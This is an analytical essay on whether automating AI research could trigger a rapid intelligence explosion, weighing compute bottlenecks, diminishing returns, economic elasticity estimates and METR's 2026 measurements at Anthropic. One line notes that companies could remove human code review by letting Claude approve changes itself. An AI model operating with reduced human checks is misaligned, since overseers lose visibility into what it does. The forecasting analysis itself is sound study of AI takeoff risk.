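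One objection to the scenario was therefore that it amounts to a bet against Amdahl's law. Building a frontier model involves many activities, and AI is much better at some than at others. Suppose there are 200 of them and AI becomes superhuman at 190. If the remaining ten used to take 1% of the time and still take as long, research can never go more than 100 times as fast. The later multipliers in AI 2027 require that the steps AI cannot accelerate take up at most 4% of the old working time for a 25-fold speedup, and at most 0.4% for a 250-fold speedup.

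Defenders of the scenario replied that the objection misunderstands the scenario's milestones. A superhuman AI researcher is by definition better than the best people at every part of AI research, including whichever part would otherwise slow down the rest. They said the law still applies until that milestone is reached, but afterwards no steps happen at human speed. The critic largely accepted this, and the argument shifted to how long it will take to build such an AI.

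AI could take a long time to learn to do all of a company's research if that research involves more kinds of work than people usually imagine. Today's tests mostly use neatly defined tasks, so they may miss some of the skills a company needs. Defenders of the fast take-off argument think that few skills outside programming and machine learning matter. Human researchers can improve a model's creative writing without being great writers, and an AI doing research could presumably do the same. Even after AI can do all of its work, a company might take some time to hand it over.

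Research can also get past a slow step before AI can do everything, if people reorganise the work around that step. Amdahl's law assumes that the other steps take as long as before, but a good assistant can shorten those too. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave the problem to Claude with little explanation. Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, instead of the usual two or three days. In the 100-hour cycle, much of that saving would shorten the wait for experiments rather than the time spent coding.

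Companies could similarly remove human review of code by letting Claude approve more changes on its own. This would speed up their work, but they would lose a check on what the AI is doing.

Under either reply, experiments still take time to run on chips. If AI made coding and judgement instant, the 100-hour cycle would still include 40 hours of waiting, so research would go 2.5 times as fast. To go faster than that with the same chips, automated researchers would have to learn as much as before from fewer or smaller experiments.

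## Whether more thinking can make up for limited compute

Researchers can rarely predict from theory how a change will affect a model, so they have to train test models to find out. More thinking can help them choose what to test, but each test still requires compute. If each test takes 1% as much compute as a company's largest training run, a hundred tests use as much as that run.

Smaller tests use less compute, but their results don't always hold for large models. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas work only on large models. For example, training on people's preferences works on GPT-3 and GPT-4, but one researcher told Forethought that it might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. A company that had tested it only on models of that size would probably have dropped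 it.

### What five researchers expected

Forethought interviewed five AI researchers in March 2024. Most of them said the time experiments take to run would be the main constraint on a company with 900 times as much research labour. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so extra labour would not speed up progress enormously. The table shows each researcher's estimates of how long the automated company would need to make progress that normally takes years, and how much faster its experiments would go if it ran them at smaller scale wherever possible.

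| Researcher | Normal progress | Time with automated research | Gain from smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years; 30 years | 2 years; 10 years | 5% |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | more than from removing all bugs |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | tenfold |
| 4 | 3 years; 10 years | under 4 months; 3 to 4 years | "massively" faster |
| 5 | 3 years; 10 years | 1 year; 1 to 2 years | 15% to 20% |

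Much of the disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. The researcher with the highest forecast expected a tenfold gain from smaller experiments, and the one with the lowest expected a 5% gain. Researchers also disagreed about whether better planning would help. One thought that competent people already choose experiments almost as well as anyone could. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, and that AI would run more of those.

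The researchers also disagreed about whether the speed-up would grow or shrink over time. Researcher 4 expected progress to be ten times as fast at first but only about three times as fast over a longer period, while researchers 1 and 5 expected the speed-up to grow. One interviewee thought returns would diminish once the company had used up the easy improvements. Another expected a new paradigm, comparable to the transformer, within three to ten years.

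In the scenario, chips for training and experiments kept arriving at the usual rate, and the AI workers had additional chips of their own. The same researchers would presumably have given lower figures if the stock of chips had been fixed. Forethought found these researchers through its own contacts and thinks they best represent people who expect fairly fast progress.

### A formula for labour and compute

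Economists often use a production function with *constant elasticity of substitution* to work out how far one input can replace another. For AI research, the inputs are research labour L and experiment compute K, and the output Y is the pace of software progress. With equal weights on the two inputs, the formula is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ determines how easily labour and compute can replace each other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). Suppose that compute K, labour L and the rate of progress Y all equal 1 today, and that ρ is −0.4. If labour grows tenfold while compute stays fixed, L^ρ falls from 1 to 0.40. K^ρ stays at 1, so the average of the two is 0.70. Raising that to the power 1/ρ, which is −2.5, gives 2.4, so progress becomes 2.4 times as fast.

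With a hundred times the labour, progress is 3.9 times as fast. More labour brings L^ρ closer to zero, but the compute term stays at one half, so progress can never be more than 5.7 times as fast. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, which Kwa uses for code. Ten times the labour then makes progress 3.2 times as fast, and there is no upper limit on how much more labour can speed it up.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 900 times | Unlimited labour |
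|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 30 | no ceiling |

A tenfold increase in labour gives nearly the same result for values between −0.4 and 0, so it would be hard to tell from data on the early stages of automation which value is right. The differences become large only at levels of labour that no company has had yet.

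How much labour a fast take-off would need depends on ρ. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, three years of progress in one year requires software to improve at six times its recent speed. If ρ is −0.4, even unlimited labour falls just short of that speed, but if ρ is −0.2, a hundred times today's labour is enough. Ten years of progress in one year requires twenty times the recent speed, which would take about 100,000 times today's labour if ρ is −0.2 but only 400 times if it is 0. The company would also have to sustain that speed as ideas get harder to find.

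### Davidson's case for a weaker bottleneck

The value of −0.4 comes from the economists Oberfield and Raval, who estimated an elasticity of about 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI used this estimate to argue that a software intelligence explosion could soon fizzle out. In his note for Forethought, Davidson reports that economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between 2 and 100. He thinks the true value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0.

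One of his reasons is that the economic data cover only a narrow range. The ratio of labour to capital in such studies often varies by a factor of about two, while automated research could raise it by a factor of thousands. The studies also count workers but don't measure the effect of workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland used a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. That speed-up is already about as large as unlimited labour could achieve with ρ at −0.4.

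Estimates of ρ also tend to be higher over longer periods. The economist Chad Jones suggested that firms gradually invent methods that suit whatever they have plenty of. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AIs could reorganise their research in days or weeks. In principle, they could replace an experiment by reasoning through a neural network's arithmetic themselves. He does not consider this practical, and it would waste compute because the AIs' thinking also runs on chips.

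A stronger argument against a low ceiling is that a ceiling of 5.7 would mean trillions of the best possible researchers could not make software improve six times as fast as a few thousand people do now. Davidson finds any ceiling below 10 implausible, because AI workers could stop unpromising experiments early, design better ones and optimise every part of the software. They could also run the same experiment at a smaller scale, which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. But this is his judgement about the point in dispute, and he concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

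He also argues that a company needs only one way to improve AI that does not depend on large experiments. It could improve the prompts and tools around a model, for example, or fine-tune many specialised versions. One of Forethought's interviewees thought that a shortage of talent limits fine-tuning more than a shortage of compute does. It is unclear how much these methods can improve AI before they too need larger experiments.

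Finally, better algorithms can let a company run more experiments on the same chips. Suppose a new algorithm halves the computation needed both to run an AI researcher and to train a small test model. The company can then have twice as many of each, and in the formula, doubling both inputs doubles the output whatever the value of ρ. The ceiling disappears as long as algorithms keep reducing the computation that experiments need.

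A sceptic can reply that useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest models. If a useful test always takes 1% of the company's compute, better algorithms make each test model more capable but do not allow more tests. Davidson answers that progress did not slow over the past decade, even though the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute and so reduced the number of near-frontier experiments that could be run. But companies also hired many more researchers during that decade, which could have made up for the drop in experiments.

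Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, despite compute bottlenecks, at 10% to 40%. He defines such an explosion as software alone making training at least 100,000 times as efficient in under a year. He also thinks it makes little difference early on whether ρ is −0.2 or 0. By the formula, however, 900 times the labour gives a tenfold speed-up if ρ is −0.2 and a thirtyfold speed-up if it is 0, and only the thirtyfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into one.

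### The Bob thought experiment

A commenter on Davidson's note thought even he took the formula too seriously. The commenter imagined a company with all of today's chips but only one researcher, Bob, who is as capable as the median employee of an AI company but thinks ten times more slowly. With ρ at −0.4 and equal weights, the formula implies that billions of superintelligent researchers would make progress less than six times as fast as Bob. Real companies already make progress far more than six times as fast as he would. The formula also fails for a company with today's staff but only an abacus for compute.

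Davidson replied that equal weights would be wrong in Bob's world. Bob could not use the chips he already had, so the company would pay almost nothing for more chips and a great deal for a second researcher. Today's companies pay very high salaries and their researchers still ask for more compute, so neither input seems to be the only bottleneck. This supports using equal weights for the present, but it does not show that the formula still holds after labour has grown a thousandfold.

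The reader's second argument was historical. Compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years since AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, while research labour had grown by only three or four. If the two inputs had been in balance in 2012 and ρ were −0.4, labour would now be so scarce relative to compute that doubling compute would speed up research by only about 1%. Companies would be unlikely to spend billions on chips for such a small gain.

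Davidson found this compelling, and it moved him further towards values of ρ above −0.2. But he pointed out that it works only if the second input is raw compute. The number of near-frontier experiments has changed much less since 2012, and if that is the input, the formula with ρ at −0.4 is still compatible with what companies do.

Another commenter objected to the historical argument. Compute has become far cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so companies would have bought more compute per researcher even if the two were rather poor substitutes. How strongly companies responded to the change in prices would indicate how well one can replace the other.

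### Evidence from four companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure that response. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each year, they estimated the number of staff, their wages, the price of compute and the amount available for research. They then compared changes in research compute per employee with changes in wages relative to the price of compute.

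In the first version of their analysis, the second input is raw compute, and the estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58. This means that when wages double relative to the price of compute, companies use about six times as much compute per employee. Labour and compute would then replace each other easily, and a fixed stock of chips would not cap progress.

The second version replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments. Computation became cheaper, but frontier models grew so much that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, and companies did not replace experiments with staff. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

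Whether a software intelligence explosion is plausible depends on the choice between the versions. Whitfill and Wu show that with an elasticity below 1, growth in their model becomes explosive only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Human researchers could then set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

They give a reason to doubt the first version. If raw compute were the right input, adding the size of frontier models to the analysis should not have changed the result, but the result changed completely. The second version has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always spent a third as much on research compute as on training. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, so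 the number cannot respond to prices. A company that cannot replace experiments with labour would look exactly the same in the data, so the low estimate may come largely from the assumption.

The other data are also rough. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Each version gave similar results in every check Whitfill and Wu tried, but repeating an analysis on the same few companies cannot show which version is right. The data also include no workers who think thirty times as fast as a person. A company would learn more by deliberately cutting some teams' compute and recording how much their research slowed.

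### Gains that appear only at large scale

Choosing experiments better may also help less if past progress came mainly from making models larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer with the LSTM, an older network design for language. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level, which takes more compute with either design. Changing the optimiser, the method that adjusts a network's numbers during training, seemed to save about the same proportion of compute at every scale.

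If these trends continue up to 10^23 operations, the total gain since the LSTM is more than 20,000-fold. Epoch AI points out that most of this gain comes from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, and that the benefits of both grow with scale. Much of the measured progress in software may therefore have come from applying these two ideas to ever larger models.

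This makes forecasts based on past progress less reliable. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that existing estimates of the returns to research come from a period when compute was growing rapidly. These estimates may include gains that only larger training runs made possible.

This section concerns a shortage of training compute, which is a separate problem from a shortage of experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists both as possible bottlenecks, along with the compute that runs AI researchers. Most models omit part of this problem, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves a full account of compute's roles to future research.

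Discovering that the transformer works well at large scale did not require a large experiment. In Epoch AI's reading of the same data, its advantage grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. A modern AI chip can perform the larger number of operations within a couple of minutes. A researcher who tested both designs at several small sizes could have seen the advantage growing and predicted an even larger one in a big model. Automated researchers could do this for thousands of ideas. It would not work for something like preference training if small models show no benefit.

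A company that stopped adding chips could still do training runs as large as its current ones. If its AI researchers found another idea as good as the transformer, it could use that idea in its next model. It would lose only the extra gains that existing ideas bring as models grow. Epoch AI doubts that such discoveries are easy, since people would otherwise have made more of them, but it cannot rule out that a vast number of AI researchers would succeed.

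The evidence for these scale effects is also limited. The experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and fewer than 10^17 for the LSTM, so the 20,000-fold gain depends on extrapolating the trends by at least five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale effects do. Data can save a lot of computation. DistilBERT, a small language model trained on the outputs of the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training compute. But this method needs a stronger model to learn from, so it helps less with training the most capable models.

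Epoch AI thinks compute bottlenecks will probably be strong. It still puts the chance of software improving by five orders of magnitude in a year at about 15%, within Davidson's range of 10% to 40% for almost the same event.

### How fast compute can grow

Companies will be able to add chips over time. If compute triples every year, as Kwa estimates, a company will have 81 times as much after four years. Paying for that growth would be hard, because even if each dollar bought a third more computation every year, the company would have to spend about 26 times as much. The growth would also depend on chip plants and power stations that take years to build, so decisions made before a take-off would largely determine how many chips are available during it.

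Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains why compute growth may slow even if investors remain willing to pay. Few investors would fund a thousandfold increase at once, because the money might be wasted. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase and look at the results before deciding on the next. Growth then depends on how long each round takes, and Epoch AI expects rounds to get longer. Compute grows tenfold a year if a round takes one year, 3.2-fold if it takes two, and 2.2-fold if it takes three.

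Abundant AI labour could help pay for chips. One of Forethought's interviewees expected a company to put some of its AI workers on profitable tasks for this purpose. AI could also improve chip designs, but factories would still have to make the improved chips.

In 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* forecast that compute growth would start slowing in about four years. OpenAI's spending projections from the same year imply a slowdown from about 2028. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues now think likely, either slowdown would come too late to prevent the start of a take-off. If full automation takes until the 2030s, companies will have to reach it while compute is growing more slowly.

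### What models predict if compute slows down

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) calculates what OpenAI's projections would mean for AI's time horizon. In its model, the horizon depends on training compute and on the efficiency of algorithms, and algorithms improve only through experiment compute. Both compute and the time horizon grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In the model, therefore, halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of the horizon, and the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

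Under OpenAI's projections, AI that completes one-month tasks half of the time arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. AI that completes them 80% of the time is delayed by seven years. This delay is longer because the more reliable AI arrives later even on the simple trend, so more of the wait falls in the period of slow growth.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use the same algorithms and differ only in compute. Time horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, although the gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models. This result supports the assumption about training compute, but it does not test the assumption that labour has no effect on algorithms. That second assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start.

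METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration in 2026, so that assumption looks too strict. The model could still be right if Anthropic's experiment compute grew much faster than before. Otherwise, something besides compute must have contributed.

In the AI Futures Project's model, labour matters much more, and delaying a training run has little effect. In late November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by six weeks while its other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. Researchers and their AI assistants can keep improving algorithms during the six weeks, and the postponed run can use what they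 find.

Keeping a new model out of research would cause a longer delay. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic will try this with a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the 14-day rule throughout a take-off, it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

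Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are this short because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

These figures depend on how the model combines labour and compute, so they cannot show whether more thinking makes up for a shortage of chips. The same model had also failed to predict the acceleration that METR reported in November.

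Lifland sees more promise in capping the compute companies use for AI research. Because automated researchers and their experiments run on chips, such a cap would limit both, whatever the value of ρ. But even a large cut might set a company back less than it seems. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute the last one took. If compute triples every year, a company that gave up half of its compute would be back at its old level in less than eight months, unless the cap stopped it from adding more.

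## Whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI improves

A company with enough compute for every experiment could still slow down, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Automating the research does not change this. If better software doubles a company's research labour but the next improvement takes three times as much work as the last, it will take longer to make.

### The threshold at r = 1

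Since r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once, each doubling of efficiency requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Cumulative effort has to grow by 41% if r is 2, and quadruple if r is 0.5.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Whenever software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who do twice as much research per month. Since the total grows by the same factor every time, each doubling also takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. With twice the labour to do it,

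next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(1/r) / 2 = current doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1)

The table starts from a first doubling of 12 months.

| r | New research needed, compared with the last doubling | Length of each doubling, in months | Five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5, 7.6 | about 48 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 12, 16, 22, 29, 39 | about 119 months |

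Ideas get harder to find in every row, but progress accelerates only in the first, where research labour grows faster than the difficulty of finding them. Davidson and Houlden's simulation uses a version of this formula in which adding researchers also makes each one less productive.

Progress can accelerate slowly. With r at 1.2 and a first doubling of 12 months, the pace of progress takes about four and a half years to double. The starting speed can matter more than r. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in their 2025 report for Forethought, consider a loop with r at only 0.7 whose first doubling takes one month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times as efficient in under a year. Progress in this loop is slowing, but software still improves much more in the first year than it does in the accelerating loop in the table.

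At r = 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in a little over nine years. This is impossible with a fixed stock of chips, so r has to fall as software approaches its physical limits. Eth and Davidson see no reason for those limits to be only slightly above human ability, since humans are probably just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science.

Some parts of the software will reach their limits much sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example that code using half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Amdahl's law also applies to compute. If two training steps each use half of the compute and AI can improve only one of them, training can become at most twice as efficient overall.

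The formula also assumes that a company can use each improvement at once, although a new model takes months to train. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use part of each gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could train a model in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to make it better. They therefore expect retraining to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

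### Chips became harder to improve and kept improving

Computer chips are the classic case of ideas getting harder to find. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Chad Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that chip density kept doubling only because companies put more and more researchers on it. They found the same pattern in other industries. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the American think tank EIG, applies their finding to the whole economy. The share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, yet productivity growth lagged.

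But r for chips is far above 1. Davidson once estimated that each doubling of cumulative research spending on computer hardware had halved the cost of computation about seven times. For the graphics chips used in AI, the figure was about five, though both may be somewhat too high. At r = 5, each halving of the cost takes only 15% more cumulative research. People still had to do the research, so chips did not set off a runaway. If ideas in AI software get harder to find only as quickly as they did in chips, automated research would accelerate easily.

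### Eth and Davidson's estimates

One can estimate r for software by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Eth and Davidson take most of their figures from Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
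| Boolean satisfiability (checking whether a set of logical conditions can all be true) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is the roughest. It comes from dividing the median type of algorithm's yearly efficiency gain, 28%, by the yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7%, which gives about 4. Eth and Davidson give the most weight to the estimate for image recognition. They add that an early Epoch AI analysis found r to be at least as high for language models.

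They then make three corrections. First, the estimates for AI mostly cover training efficiency. Better tools around a model and methods that make it run faster multiply this gain, which could raise r by up to a factor of two. Second, new capabilities could raise r by another factor of two, because efficiency figures largely miss them. These two corrections bring the estimate to between 1 and 4. The third lowers it to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made the past gains while their supply of compute was growing.

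All three corrections are judgements, and they affect the result more than the data do. With only the last correction, which halves r, the estimate for image recognition would fall from 1.4 to 0.7, and the loop would fade. The case for acceleration therefore depends heavily on gains that nobody has measured well.

### Counting compute's share

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, made similar estimates from the number of published papers. Their central values were also above 1 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, but were very uncertain. They doubted that papers are a good measure of effort. For example, a count of papers about language misses the research on images that largely produced residual connections, which are shortcuts between a network's layers that language models also use.

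Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure based on OpenAI. Between 2022 and 2025, its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They give compute a weight of two-thirds, its estimated share of research spending, so total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Training efficiency grew about threefold a year, which puts r at roughly 0.96. This measure leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r.

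Their most important objection is that automation multiplies research labour, which accounts for only a third of research effort. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, doubling labour with the same compute produces only 26% more research (2^(1/3) = 1.26). The next doubling time is then the current one multiplied by 2^(1/r − 1/3), so progress accelerates only if r is above 3. All of Ho and Whitfill's estimates are below 3.

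At r = 1.2, this change makes each doubling take 41% longer than the last, instead of 11% less time. Five doublings take 135 months instead of 48.

Eth and Davidson halve r to account for fixed compute, while Ho and Whitfill cut it to a third. These corrections are similar, so much of the disagreement comes from the other two corrections, which raise r before this cut. If better algorithms let a company run proportionally more experiments on the same chips, as Davidson argues, r doesn't need to be cut for fixed compute.

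Ho and Whitfill also doubt that the model behind r works at such extremes. Economists designed it for whole economies in which research grows by a few percent a year. It sets no limit on parallel work, so it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress at once. It also represents better AI as more workers, but a smarter model may find ideas that no number of weaker ones would. Infinitely many copies of GPT-2, for example, would achieve little. Treating better AI as more workers could mean that r is too low.

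### How much has software really improved?

Estimates of r also depend on how fast software has improved, which people still dispute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, argues that the usual figures for training efficiency are misleading. The post attributes less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year, to better learning algorithms, excluding the transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. Its author has never trained a language model and wrote the post quickly, so these numbers are rough guesses.

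As a check, the post uses nanochat, a program by Andrej Karpathy that trains a small language model for $73. The model matches GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. The post suggests that this 600-fold saving could be the product of a 6-fold saving from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from code that uses the chips better, and 8-fold from better data.

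On this breakdown, software improved 100-fold in seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year. If research effort tripled each year over that period, r would be about 0.6. Without the gain from data, it would be about 0.3. So it matters whether automated researchers can keep improving data, and much of the best data currently comes from paid experts.

GPT-2 may be a poor test because companies have not been trying hard to improve models of that size. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers found methods suited to large models because they expected to keep getting more compute. With a fixed stock of chips, they would look for methods that get more out of small training runs. Estimates of what they could find would then be too low if based on past data.

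### How strong the loop is now

Tom Cunningham, Whitfill and seven other economists wrote that paper to measure the loop before AI does all the research. They call an acceleration *self-sustaining* if it would continue without any growth in staff or compute. In their model, this happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

loop strength = returns to research × growth in research effort per unit of capability × growth in capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency

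They set the first number, which corresponds to r, at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so the loop sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain doubles the company's research effort, or roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the switch would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

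Cunningham and his colleagues had almost no direct evidence for the second number, so they estimated it from Anthropic's staff poll. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown any productivity gain from AI. If staff have since become four times as productive, each point added about 9%. This is below the threshold, even though the poll probably overstates the gain.

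The 9% is also generous because it is based on staff productivity alone, which is only part of research effort. The table adjusts for this using Redwood Research's conversion from uplift to research speed, and shows how many times stronger the loop would have to be to sustain itself. The last column uses a 2026 Epoch AI estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year.

| Uplift since February 2025 | If algorithms improve threefold a year | If they improve tenfold a year |
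|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Redwood Research's guess for Mythos Preview) | 10 times | 5 times |
| 2.5 (Kwa's final guess) | 5 times | 2.3 times |
| 4 (staff poll) | 3.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 4, without the conversion | 1.8 times | already strong enough |

Naam estimates that the loop is five to ten times too weak. In the middle column, that corresponds to an uplift of about 1.6 to 2.4, which is plausible for the first half of 2026. He also thinks benchmark scores exaggerate how much a model can contribute to research. GPT-5.6 Sol's ECI score implies that it can complete four-hour tasks 80% of the time. Four hours is 16 times the 15 minutes found for research tasks at OpenAI, although Naam acknowledges that the tasks are not directly comparable.

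These estimates describe a loop in which people still do much of the work, so they do not contradict Eth and Davidson, who ask what happens after full automation. The important difference is how much research effort rises when software becomes twice as efficient. The poll's uplift and Redwood's conversion imply that it currently rises by about 24%. In Eth and Davidson's basic formula, it rises by 100% once AI does all the work. Ho and Whitfill would expect a rise of only 26% even then, because the chips stay the same.

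Naam argues that diminishing returns would remain even if autonomous AI did all the research and coding. That is surely right, but full automation would also remove the need to wait for people. This could make the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research much stronger than it is today, even if ideas got no easier to find.

The loop may already have strengthened without this showing in an average over 16 points. If uplift doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, for example, each of the last four points would have added about 19%, above the paper's threshold. The paper finds that the effect has been growing. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call their calculation "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

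One experiment shows steeply diminishing returns for an AI agent. METR gave the agent increasing amounts of money to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agent found cheap improvements at first, but its progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars. Returns to human work fell much more slowly, with each further 1% of speed costing about $2,500. The agent's result comes from a single run. It also shows how quickly one model stops finding improvements, whereas in a self-improvement loop a better model would take over the search.

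### What growing research effort can hide

Garicano and Imas think ideas in AI research are getting harder to find, based on the cost of progress and an economic model of the loop. They find that AI has been improving faster, but each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last.

The loop can continue without fading even as costs rise. At r = 1.2, for example, each doubling takes almost 80% more research than the one before. Garicano and Imas's evidence counts against a runaway only if costs rise faster than better AI can expand the research. Spending is also an imperfect measure of research. If companies bid up researchers' salaries, they pay more for the same work. Competing companies may also pay several teams to make the same discovery. Both would make ideas look harder to find than they are.

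Falling compute prices have the opposite effect, because a company can run more experiments without spending more. Estimating research effort from spending requires a price index that covers both salaries and compute. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, no existing index is suitable.

Rapid growth in research effort can also hide that ideas are getting harder to find. Suppose r is 1 and effort triples every year. Software efficiency then triples every year too. If effort stopped growing, the next tripling of efficiency would take 1.8 years and the one after that 5.5 years. A forecaster could have predicted this slowdown from earlier data on effort, but not from data on efficiency alone.

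This makes it hard to interpret faster progress in 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting only staff and experiments misses this extra effort and makes ideas look easier to find than they are. *Iron Makes Iron* reports that some critics of METR's November study think spending on compute drives Anthropic's gains and is growing even faster than those gains. If they are right, the pace of progress could double even with r well below 1.

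Ho and Whitfill think experiments would now help more than further analysis of existing data. A company could give its researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group discovers. It could also vary algorithms and data separately to measure how much progress comes from each. The 2026 paper suggests two cheaper options. A company could use AI agents in place of human staff in such an experiment, or ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But testing whether new ideas work in the largest models takes as much compute as a frontier training run, so only a few companies could do it.

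## What measurements of 2026 show about acceleration

Outsiders have mostly had to rely on what AI companies choose to publish about the speed of their research. In 2026 Anthropic let METR staff work with its data for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. The assessment is the most direct evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up the development of better AI.

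### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

Mowshowitz reproduces METR's list of what it could see, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, past efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

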